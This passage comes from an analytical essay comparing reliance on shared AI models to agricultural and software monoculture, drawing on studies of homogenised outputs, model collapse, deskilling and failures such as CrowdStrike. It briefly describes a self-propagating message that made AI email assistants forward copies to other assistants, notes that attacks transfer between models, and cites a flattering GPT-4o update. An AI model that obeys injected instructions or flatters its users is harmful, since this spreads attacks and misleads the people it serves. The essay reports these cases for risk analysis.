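Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning them based on "a quick analogy with agriculture". They accept Peng and Garg's point about the number of jobs, and they reject the argument that a shared algorithm will leave the same people unemployed year after year. Rankings can change as people gain qualifications or experience, and a set of different algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. This is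 a good reply to the claim that exclusion must increase, but it is less reassuring for someone whose disadvantage comes from a feature that the shared algorithm misreads and that she can't change.

They also question whether human recruiters make independent errors. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents, so going back to human judgement might replace one shared bias with another. In that case, the recruiters in the three-candidate example would lose some of their advantage.

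A shared system could preserve the benefit of independent opinions by averaging them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates and compared a single noisy score, separate scores for each firm, and one shared score that averaged the separate ones. The average produced the best hires, separate scores did almost as well, and the single noisy score did worst. But someone would still have to produce the separate assessments, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt would be practical.

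The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive concerns learning. A platform that always shows recruiters the candidates it currently rates highest gets no new information about the others. If the first few recruiters skip a good candidate's profile, the platform may stop showing it, and nobody discovers the mistake. Recruiters who find people in other ways, such as at career fairs, may still come across her. An algorithm can also help uncover such candidates by giving extra credit to those it has little information about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that tested this approach on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. It selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates only by estimated quality. However, each employer would rather interview the safest candidate and let a competitor take the risk of finding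 out about the rest.

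## Whether shared models narrow what people write and know

Just as an employer who relies on a shared ranking may never meet the candidates at the bottom, someone who relies on a chatbot for ideas may never come across the ones it seldom produces. This would be a shared deficiency, like the vitamin deficiency that causes pellagra. It could do harm only if the leading models all leave out much the same things and their users don't get them elsewhere.

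### How alike the models' answers are

Researchers test for narrowness with requests that have many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 100 such requests from about 26,000 that people had sent to chatbots. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. To compare answers, they used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Matching lists have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

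When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. In the best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. On a chart of their 1,250 answers, most fell in a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

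Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the data with a stricter baseline. They used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The models do seem to converge, but a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of this than a comparison with answers to different requests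 suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model note what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90 percent compared it to a river and 3 percent to weaving. Of the answers from fifteen newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 percent used a river. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied, because most answers used the same idea. Time was an unusually narrow topic, though. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

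People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just reflect human writing. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people, which the Hivemind study does not, though it uses different tasks. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. For the main analysis, they kept seven models, each from a different developer, and measured the average distance (1 minus similarity) between two respondents' answers. The effect size is the gap between models and people in standard deviations, and psychologists usually consider 0.8 large.

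| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of new uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Write a chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The models' answers were about as original as people's when judged one at a time. They scored slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third. Someone who saw only one model's answers would have no reason to think anything was missing.

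The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the measure counts every difference as variety, including careless answers from bored participants. Models also tend to phrase things alike, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the effect size was still 1.1 when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for objects. They published the study in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, with the same conclusion.

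As with errors, changing suppliers would have made little difference. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441 on the object test, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers.

If the missing variety is still in the models, like the niacin in untreated maize, better instructions should bring it out. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold and original as possible and promised them $200 for the top score. The distance on the object test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. But telling the models to be as generic as possible also raised the distance to 0.492, so part of the gain may be unrelated to creativity.

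Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, including one that asked the model to avoid whatever most models would write. The most effective one cut the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for proposed solutions to problems. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still tended to propose the same digital gadgets and services. Better prompts can apparently recover some of the missing variety, but nobody has shown how much.

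### What happens to people's writing

Narrow output does little harm if people treat it as one source among several. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers got story ideas from a language model. Their stories were rated more creative than those of writers who worked alone, but they were also more alike.

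Later studies mostly agree. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect, which was stronger when the task left less room for different answers. A conference paper on the same results, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The gaps Wenger and Kenett found between models and people were four to seven times as large. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but based on it, people seem to change or discard much of what a model gives them.

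*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes one trial in which 200 people wrote a short story and another in which 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality, and the other half could earn one for technical quality.

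Most people who had the assistant asked it for a complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up in". The first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so editing restored a good deal of variety, but not all of it. In 19 of 28 comparisons of meaning and style, the submitted texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who had no AI.

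In the camera trial, rewarding originality made AI-assisted texts more varied on six of seven measures. The effect was in the same direction in the story trial, but that trial was too small to be conclusive. People rewarded for originality kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. In the story trial, those who copied least wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. But they chose how much to copy, so they may have had firmer ideas of their own. More experienced AI users copied more, so practice with AI did not seem to help keep writing varied.

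These results resemble the second part of the pellagra story, in which the harm depended on what else people ate. They may also help explain why Metaculus forecasters, whose reputations depend on accuracy, showed no clear sign of adopting the models' errors.

The largest study of ideas outside the laboratory, Johnson, Duckworth and Green's *Creative link between words and ideas weakening AI era*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to American colleges from before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. Other things may also have changed, but three controlled experiments that gave people AI produced the same pattern. An admissions officer reading the later essays would notice the more varied vocabulary first, much as a farmer reading a seed catalogue in 1970 saw many different hybrids.

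*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025) seems to find the reverse. It draws on more than 880,000 texts and reports that AI rewriting preserved the core content but cut variation in the complexity of the writing by 21 to 50 percent. A Scimex press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), adds that variation dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared. This result is compatible with the earlier one if the effect depends on the task. A person who asks a model to polish a finished text has already supplied the ideas, while an applicant who asks for a draft has not. Less variation in complexity is not always a loss, because it also falls when a model untangles a writer's worst sentences.

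Using AI only to polish a text may still change its content. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar. In a separate user study, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side on the assigned question. AI-assisted writing may lack definite opinions, which is more specific than saying it lacks "variety" and easier to check.

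The effect may outlast the use of AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-day experiment with a follow-up survey 30 days later. The boost to creativity disappeared without ChatGPT, but the participants' work remained more alike. A lasting effect would be a worrying difference from pellagra, since patients recovered within months on a better diet, but this is a single experiment from the early days of chatbots.

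### Models that learn from models

People publish what they write with AI, and developers collect it to train the next models. If this goes on long enough, the models may lose rare content and eventually produce inaccurate or repetitive text. Researchers call this model collapse.

Rare content can disappear by chance alone. Suppose that one document in a thousand contains a certain idea, and that a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them does. A second model trained only on those documents then cannot learn the idea, and neither can any later model. If each model writes 1,000 documents for the next, the chance that the idea has disappeared is about 73 percent after five rounds and 84 percent after ten. An idea found in half the documents has almost no chance of disappearing over the same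 ten rounds. Biologists call this process genetic drift when it removes rare genes from small populations.

Real models make matters worse because they tend to favour likely text, so rare ideas decline faster than they would by chance alone. They also make mistakes, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

Training does the most damage when it runs for many rounds and model output replaces human writing. Keeping even a little human text limits the damage. If a tenth of the documents in each round came from the original collection, a lost idea would have roughly a one in ten chance of returning each time.

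Current practice only partly meets the conditions. Developers do train models on the output of others, sometimes deliberately, as in distillation, and web pages gathered since 2022 include an unknown amount of AI text. But this text mostly adds to human writing instead of replacing it, and developers can keep older collections and discard poor output. Models have also become much more capable since 2022, which rules out a severe general collapse. A slow loss of rare ideas is harder to rule out, because a model can lose them while improving at mathematics and programming.

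Knowledge collapse, a society's decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas, is a wider claim because it concerns what people know as well as what models produce. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes an opinion paper whose authors fear that it could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. Knowledge collapse doesn't require retraining, because people could stop asking for most of the books in a library even if every book were still there.

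Repeated use can also narrow output without retraining. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems ran in a loop without human guidance. The loop began with a prime minister under stress and ended with a picture of an empty room with fancy furnishings. Jo and Raghavan's participants, by contrast, kept intervening, and their texts grew more varied as they worked.

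### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would resist collapse better than one. They used Wikipedia text and the smallest versions of two old model families, OPT and GPT-2. In separate runs, they divided the same amount of text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 initially identical copies of a model. Each copy trained on its own share, so each of the 16 got a sixteenth of the text.

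Each model then continued short passages of the original text. Hodel and West pooled the continuations, shuffled them and divided them equally among the models as training text for the next round. After each of the ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text that was not in their training data. The score, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely next fragments a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

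At first a single model did best because it was trained on all the human text. Its average score remained the best over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2. After that, perplexity rose quickly in the setups with only one or two models. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best in both families, so dividing the text further hurt average performance more than it helped over that period. When the researchers ran OPT for 20 rounds, the best number of models was higher than four.

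A larger version of OPT, with 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, collapsed faster when there were only one or two models. Over ten rounds, it did best with 16 models, the most that Hodel and West tried. Replacing a tenth of the AI text with original text in each round mainly helped the single model, which reduced the advantage of having more models but barely changed which number was best. Making the models choose words more randomly had little effect at moderate settings but badly hurt the groups with many models at the highest setting.

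Hodel and West suggest two reasons why using more models helps. First, text written by one model may contain something that another lacks, whereas a single model's text only repeats its own habits. Second, dividing the text among models means that each trains on less of it, which helps once the text has become poor. The second reason has little to do with diversity, and a single model that trained on less AI text might gain some of the same benefit. Hodel and West concluded from further checks that the amount of text can't explain the whole result, but their main comparison changes both diversity and the amount of text per model at once.

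The title also claims more than perplexity can show. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text on average, and rare ideas contribute little to an average. The experiment is good evidence about the decline of small models in a closed loop, but weaker evidence about the loss of knowledge. It also provides little evidence about today's market, where companies collect much the same web pages instead of training on separate shares of human writing. Another such company would therefore not add what the extra models added in the experiment.

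### Counting models by their shares

To measure diversity, Hodel and West borrowed a formula from ecology, the exponential of Shannon entropy. If model *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the total, the effective number of models is

$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Bigr)$$

Suppose four models have 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of all use. The sum in the brackets is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.285 + 0.150, or about 1.14, and its exponential is about 3.1. By this measure, a market with these shares is as diverse as one with 3.1 equally popular models. Four equal shares would give 4, and a single model with the whole market would give 1. In the experiment all shares were equal, so the effective number was the same as the number of models.

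The formula uses only the shares, so it gives 3.1 whether the four models have nothing in common or are near copies. Hodel and West's 16 models counted as 16 from the start, although they were versions of one model trained on random pieces of one collection. The formula for correlated errors does account for similarity, but it assumes that every source has equal weight.

Another measure from ecology, Rao's quadratic entropy, accounts for both shares and differences. It is the average difference between two items picked at random, with a difference of zero if the same one is picked twice. If each pair of the four models has the maximum difference of 1, the result is 0.635. If the shares stay the same but each pair differs by only 0.1, it falls to 0.064. It is hard to decide how to measure the difference between two models, and Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams disagree about it.

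### How far the comparison with vitamins holds

The body needs a certain amount of each vitamin, and too little causes a recognisable disease. Nobody has established a similar requirement for ideas. If four out of five metaphors for time compare it to a river, there is no agreed number that a society needs to judge this against, and no disease that would indicate a shortage.

The comparison works better for particular knowledge with a practical use, such as a farming method, because a trial could detect the harm from lacking it. For a loss of variety in general, the closest thing to a symptom may be a problem that stays unsolved because everyone tries the same approach. Such a problem is hard to recognise because nobody knows which neglected approach would have worked. Scientific forestry in Germany may be a closer parallel than pellagra. According to *Culture in the Code*, timber production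 rose at first, and the damage from clearing everything except the timber trees became visible only after several generations.

Researchers have one advantage over the doctors who studied beriberi, because plenty of writing survives from before chatbots. Wenger and Kenett checked their results against creativity tests that people had taken in person before language models were common, and found broadly similar variety. New comparisons are harder to make. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

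Without an agreed requirement, it is also unclear what a remedy should achieve. Millers could add a known dose of niacin and watch pellagra decline, but a developer could raise a model's diversity score without giving anyone a new idea. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the entropy formula to their 750 metaphors about time and got an effective number of 6.2 comparisons. Much of that came from five models that often replied with a list instead of choosing one metaphor. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.9.

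## Where the comparison fails

Relying on AI models differs from relying on crops in more ways than the lack of an agreed requirement for ideas. Some of the differences make AI dependence safer than the food cases suggest, and others make it riskier.

### How a fault reaches people

Most AI faults don't spread from user to user the way a fungus spreads from plant to plant. Each plant infected with corn blight releases spores that infect others, so the disease could start in a few southern states early in 1970 and reach Minnesota by late August. By contrast, everyone who used the flattering version of GPT-4o got it from OpenAI, not from another user.

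AI faults spread faster than crop diseases but are easier to contain. The corn blight took months to cross the country, while OpenAI's update reached its users in about a day. But a faulty model does no direct harm to people who use a different one, and the fault stops spreading when the developer withdraws the model. The corn fungus survived the winter in the fields and could spread again in 1971.

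Some AI failures do spread from one system to another, as a fungus spreads between plants. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote a message that made AI email assistants send copies of it to other people's assistants, which then did the same. A model trained on another model's output can also pick up that model's faults. The fungus will become a better comparison if AI agents exchange many more messages with one another than they do now.

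### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The best-known evidence that variety protects crops comes from Yunnan, in southwestern China. Spiro cites it when he compares AI models' shared forecasting errors with agricultural monoculture. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes work with farmers who grew two kinds of rice. Hybrid rice resisted blast, a fungal disease, fairly well. Glutinous (sticky) rice was valuable but highly susceptible, and farmers sprayed susceptible varieties with fungicide up to eight times a season.

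In 1998 the farmers of five townships planted mixtures in all their rice fields, 812 hectares in total. They grew the hybrid at its usual density and added one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid. In 1999 the project grew to ten townships and 3,342 hectares. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, the researchers divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each kind of rice alone (the team's fuller account, in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001).

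In 1998 rice blast killed about 20 percent of the grain-bearing branches on glutinous rice grown alone, but only about 1 percent on glutinous rice mixed with hybrid rice. Zhu and colleagues found that mixing reduced overall severity by 94 percent. Blast on the hybrid rice was also 1 to 25 percent less severe in 1998 and 59 percent less severe on average in 1999. By the second year farmers needed no fungicide on the leaves.

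The glutinous rice yielded 89 percent more in the mixtures than alone, after adjusting for the smaller area it occupied. Mixed fields produced 0.8 to 0.9 tonnes more rice per hectare than fields of hybrid rice. Disease control accounts for only part of these gains. The glutinous plants stood 35 to 40 centimetres above the hybrids, so they probably got more light, and the mixed fields had extra rows. The blast figures are therefore better evidence of protection than the yield figures.

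The project had no comparison townships where farmers kept growing each kind of rice separately. Its small plots of pure glutinous rice stood among mixed fields, which probably released fewer spores than a whole district of glutinous rice would have. If so, the experiment understated the benefit of mixing. But the result doesn't extend to every mixture. Berkelaar (2004), in *Increased Yields, Less Disease*, notes that some combinations the team tried did not control blast. Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, describe the effect of mixing on pests as highly variable and often unpredictable. In *Upland rice varietal mixtures in Madagascar*, mixing reduced blast but did not affect striga, a parasitic weed.

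### Why mixing protects rice better than it protects AI users

Mixing varieties works mainly because many of the fungus's spores land on plants they can't infect. Suppose that in a field of susceptible rice each diseased plant infects six others. If only one plant in five is susceptible and the spores land at random, each diseased plant infects only 1.2 others. Starting from one diseased plant, the fifth round of infection produces 7,776 new cases in the first field and about 2.5 in the second. Reducing the share of susceptible plants to a fifth therefore nearly eliminates the epidemic over those five rounds.

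In general, if a diseased plant infects *N* others in a pure stand and a fraction *p* of the plants are susceptible, each round multiplies the number of cases by *Np*. The growth rate per round is the logarithm of that number:

$$\ln(Np) = \ln N + \ln p$$

Disease spreads more slowly as the share of susceptible plants falls, in line with the logarithm of that share. The plant pathologist Kurt Leonard derived a relationship of this kind in 1969, and a chapter by Christopher Mundt in Mew and colleagues' volume reports that experiments have confirmed it for several cereal diseases. Resistant plants also block spores, and *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control* adds that spores that fail to infect a plant can prime its defences against other spores.

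In Yunnan, the susceptible plants were healthier because of their neighbours, but mixing AI models does not have this multiplying effect. If a fifth of companies use a faulty model, a fifth have the fault, and each is as badly off as if every company had it.

The arrangement of varieties matters. In an earlier trial in Yunnan, researchers planted different varieties in adjacent fields of about a fifteenth of a hectare each, and blast was still severe in the susceptible fields. The AI equivalent would be a market in which each company relies on one model but different companies choose different ones. This works better for AI than for rice because faults rarely spread between companies. It limits how many companies fail together but doesn't protect a company whose own model fails.

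To protect itself, a company has to give the same task to several models and have someone compare the answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of tasks, so a comparison can expose 90 percent of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on 5.5 percent of tasks, and a comparison can expose only 45 percent of them. When the answers differ, the company still has to find out which model was right. A rice plant is protected without anyone checking anything, so AI dependence is riskier in this respect.

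### When likeness means being right

Much of the similarity between good AI models comes from giving the same correct answers. Crops have no counterpart to this, because a plant's cytoplasm or resistance genes can't be correct or incorrect. A breeder can replace one harmless gene with another and lose nothing, but a developer can't change a model's right answer without making it wrong.

Likeness is therefore less worrying in AI than in crops, and variety can cost more. Suppose a hospital can use one model that is right 95 percent of the time or take a majority vote among three that are each right 80 percent of the time. Even if the three make completely independent errors, their vote is right only 89.6 percent of the time:

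$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Farmers face a milder version of this choice when an old variety resists a disease but yields less grain. The Yunnan farmers largely avoided it by adding rows of glutinous rice without planting less hybrid rice.

Shared errors still matter even if models usually agree because they are right, and these errors may become a larger part of the problem as models improve. A user who has seen the leading models agree thousands of times, nearly always correctly, has little reason to check the next answer. An employer or hospital that wants variety should check whether the models make different mistakes, which a general measure of their similarity won't show.

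### Quick repairs for faults that people notice

Resistant corn seed took a growing season to produce, while OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model within days. This speed is an advantage of AI, but it helps only after somebody notices the fault. A fault that takes a day to repair can still last six months if nobody notices it.

Shelby borrows the term "grey failure" from computer engineering, where it describes a component that is neither working properly nor clearly broken. He argues that AI usually fails this way. In his example, a lender starts serving a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time, but less accurately, because the new customers differ from the people in its training data. Rolling the model back would not help, because the model has not changed.

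Restoring an earlier version of a model can't supply something that every version has lacked, such as knowledge of a neglected farming method. The developer first has to find and add the missing material. The ability to restore earlier versions therefore makes AI much safer than crops when a fault is sudden and obvious, but gives it no clear advantage when the harm is slow and hard to see.

### Storing grain and storing models

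Stored grain helped make up for the corn lost in 1970, but a company cannot store access to a hosted model. It can save old answers, but it cannot get answers to new questions once the service stops.

Open-weight models are in some ways a better reserve than grain. The parameters of even a very large one fit on an ordinary hard drive, and they do not rot or run out. But running such a model quickly takes specialised processors that most companies don't own. If a popular AI service failed and thousands of companies tried to rent processors at once, many might find none available.

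The reserve also has to suit the job. Shelby points out that even if a model is accurate, fair and well documented, a firm that has never rehearsed working without it can still be exposed. Like a village with stored grain but no mill, a bank that downloads an open model but never tests it on its own loan applications may not be able to use its reserve when it needs it.

Storing a model also gives up some of the advantage of central repair, because a developer can correct a hosted model for everyone but cannot correct copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A saved copy protects against later bad updates but keeps any undiscovered flaw it had when it was saved. Overall, companies that rely only on hosted models are less prepared for a failure than countries with full granaries, but companies that have tested an open model may be better prepared than those countries.

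### Whether people can stop using AI

People can stop using AI, at least for work they still know how to do, whereas they can't stop eating while they wait for a better harvest. This may be the biggest difference in AI's favour, and it depends on whether people keep their skills.

The most discussed evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system late in 2021. The system was on only some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

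The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the clinics introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

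The comparison was not randomised, and other things besides the AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled from one period to the next. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

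Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than before they had any AI. This is hard to explain by a loss of unassisted skill alone, because a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI's help, or changes in patients and workload may have lowered detection in all examinations. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because regular use of AI had already weakened their doctors' unassisted work.

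Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the one in the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
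|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced group seemed to improve, but this gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, because the three with the lowest initial detection rates did few examinations in the last period. The less experienced group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could hide a small loss of skill.

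*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. Here too, one might have expected doctors to improve with practice anyway.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian results may not conflict. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the 6-point fall in Poland. The AI also did not help those Norwegian doctors while it was on, so they had little reason to rely on it. And the Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If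 they are right, a hospital that loses its AI would perform worse for a few weeks and then recover.

People who are still learning may have more to lose. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), volunteers worked on fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that would give them the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone.

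A design flaw in the first experiment exaggerated the gap between people who had used the assistant and people who had worked alone. That experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying. A second experiment, with 667 volunteers, began by testing everyone without AI. The gap shrank, with the assistant group scoring 71 percent and the others 77. In the assistant group, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76, about the same as people who had worked alone. The comparison between answers and hints is weaker evidence because the volunteers chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well on the opening test.

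The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and volunteers were paid the same whether or not their answers were right. People with the assistant had also practised less on the harder problems, so part of the gap is learning they missed rather than skill they lost. Missed learning may be the more serious problem for society, because an experienced doctor can probably go back to working without AI, but a hospital cannot fall back on doctors who never learned to work without it. On this point, AI dependence is safer than food dependence today, but it will stay safer only if people keep practising.

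### Attackers who look for weaknesses

The new fungal strain that blighted corn with Texas cytoplasm apparently arose once, by accident. An attacker can deliberately choose a popular AI model, try thousands of inputs on it, keep a successful one secret and use it against many targets on the same day.

Crop pathogens adapt through natural selection, which is slower than an attacker's deliberate search. Mundt explains that when farmers plant one resistance gene widely, they favour any fungal strain that can overcome it. Some plant scientists feared that mixed crops would likewise breed strains able to attack several varieties at once, but limited field observations have not shown this happening quickly. In AI, some attacks written for one company's model already work on others, which further reduces the protection a second model gives.

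Breeders in the 1960s could test corn only against fungal strains that had already appeared, but an AI developer can hire people to invent new attacks on its model before release. The outcome depends partly on who finds a weakness first, and a developer has to find most of them while an attacker may need only one. On balance, AI dependence is riskier because attackers look for weaknesses deliberately, which a fungus does not.

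### Software monoculture as a closer comparison

Ordinary software resembles AI more than corn does, since attackers study it and suppliers can update it centrally. Security specialists argued about software monoculture long before anyone worried about base models. In January 2003, a program called Slammer copied itself between machines running Microsoft's database software and infected most of the vulnerable ones within about ten minutes. That September, when more than nine in ten desktop computers ran Microsoft's Windows, Dan Geer and six colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*.

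Geer and his colleagues argued that a single flaw could disable most of the world's computers at once. They thought Microsoft made this problem worse by tying its programs closely together, which made them more complex and harder to leave. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The publisher was a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft, and Geer promptly lost his job at a security firm whose clients included Microsoft, but neither fact affects whether the argument was right.

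Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that uniform systems are easier to defend, since many attacks exploit poor configuration. An organisation can have experts configure one standard system well, but it may have nobody who understands five different ones. For flaws in the software itself, they favoured "artificial diversity", in which a manufacturer automatically rearranges each copy of a program in memory so that an attack designed for one copy fails on another. Users notice no difference between the copies.

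In a 2010 essay, Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, had second thoughts. He wrote that computers with the same software still differ in their settings and protections, that variety is expensive, and that two or three suppliers offer little of it compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. He added that a mixed network can be less secure, because an attacker may get in through the weakest system.

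The disagreement depends partly on how many systems an attacker needs to break into. If two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious break-in during a year, a company that uses both has a 19 percent chance that at least one will be broken into and a 1 percent chance that both will. If one break-in is enough to steal all its customer records, adding the second system nearly doubles the risk of theft. If the company needs only one working system to stay open, the second cuts the risk of closure by 90 percent. Similarly, a second AI model helps protect against an outage, but if both models can read confidential files, it also gives attackers another way in.

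Artificial diversity is harder to achieve in AI models than in ordinary software. Rearranging a program's memory can block attacks that rely on a particular layout without changing the program's answers. A model's useful behaviour and its weaknesses both come from the same parameters, so there is no obvious way to vary the weaknesses without also changing the useful behaviour. The nearest equivalent is to train copies of a model with different random choices, but when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model in this way, the copies still made many of the same mistakes.

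A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the largest failure of this kind. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, and because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1 percent of the total. But they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Anyone who judged the danger by Falcon's share of all computers would have greatly underestimated it.

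CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already loaded it crashed whenever they started and so could not receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working again.

This case supports both sides of the debate. Apple and Linux computers kept running, which fits Geer's argument. But even with no change in the market, CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage by sending the update to a few customers first. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates. AI developers can also stage their releases, but a trial catches only faults that its users recognise, and the people who tried OpenAI's flattering model liked it.

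A hosted AI model should usually be easier to repair than Falcon was, because the faulty part is on the developer's computers and the customer's machines still work. This advantage shrinks as companies let AI agents change files, settings and payments on their own systems. Even though the developer can replace a faulty agent within the hour, each customer will have to find and undo what it did.
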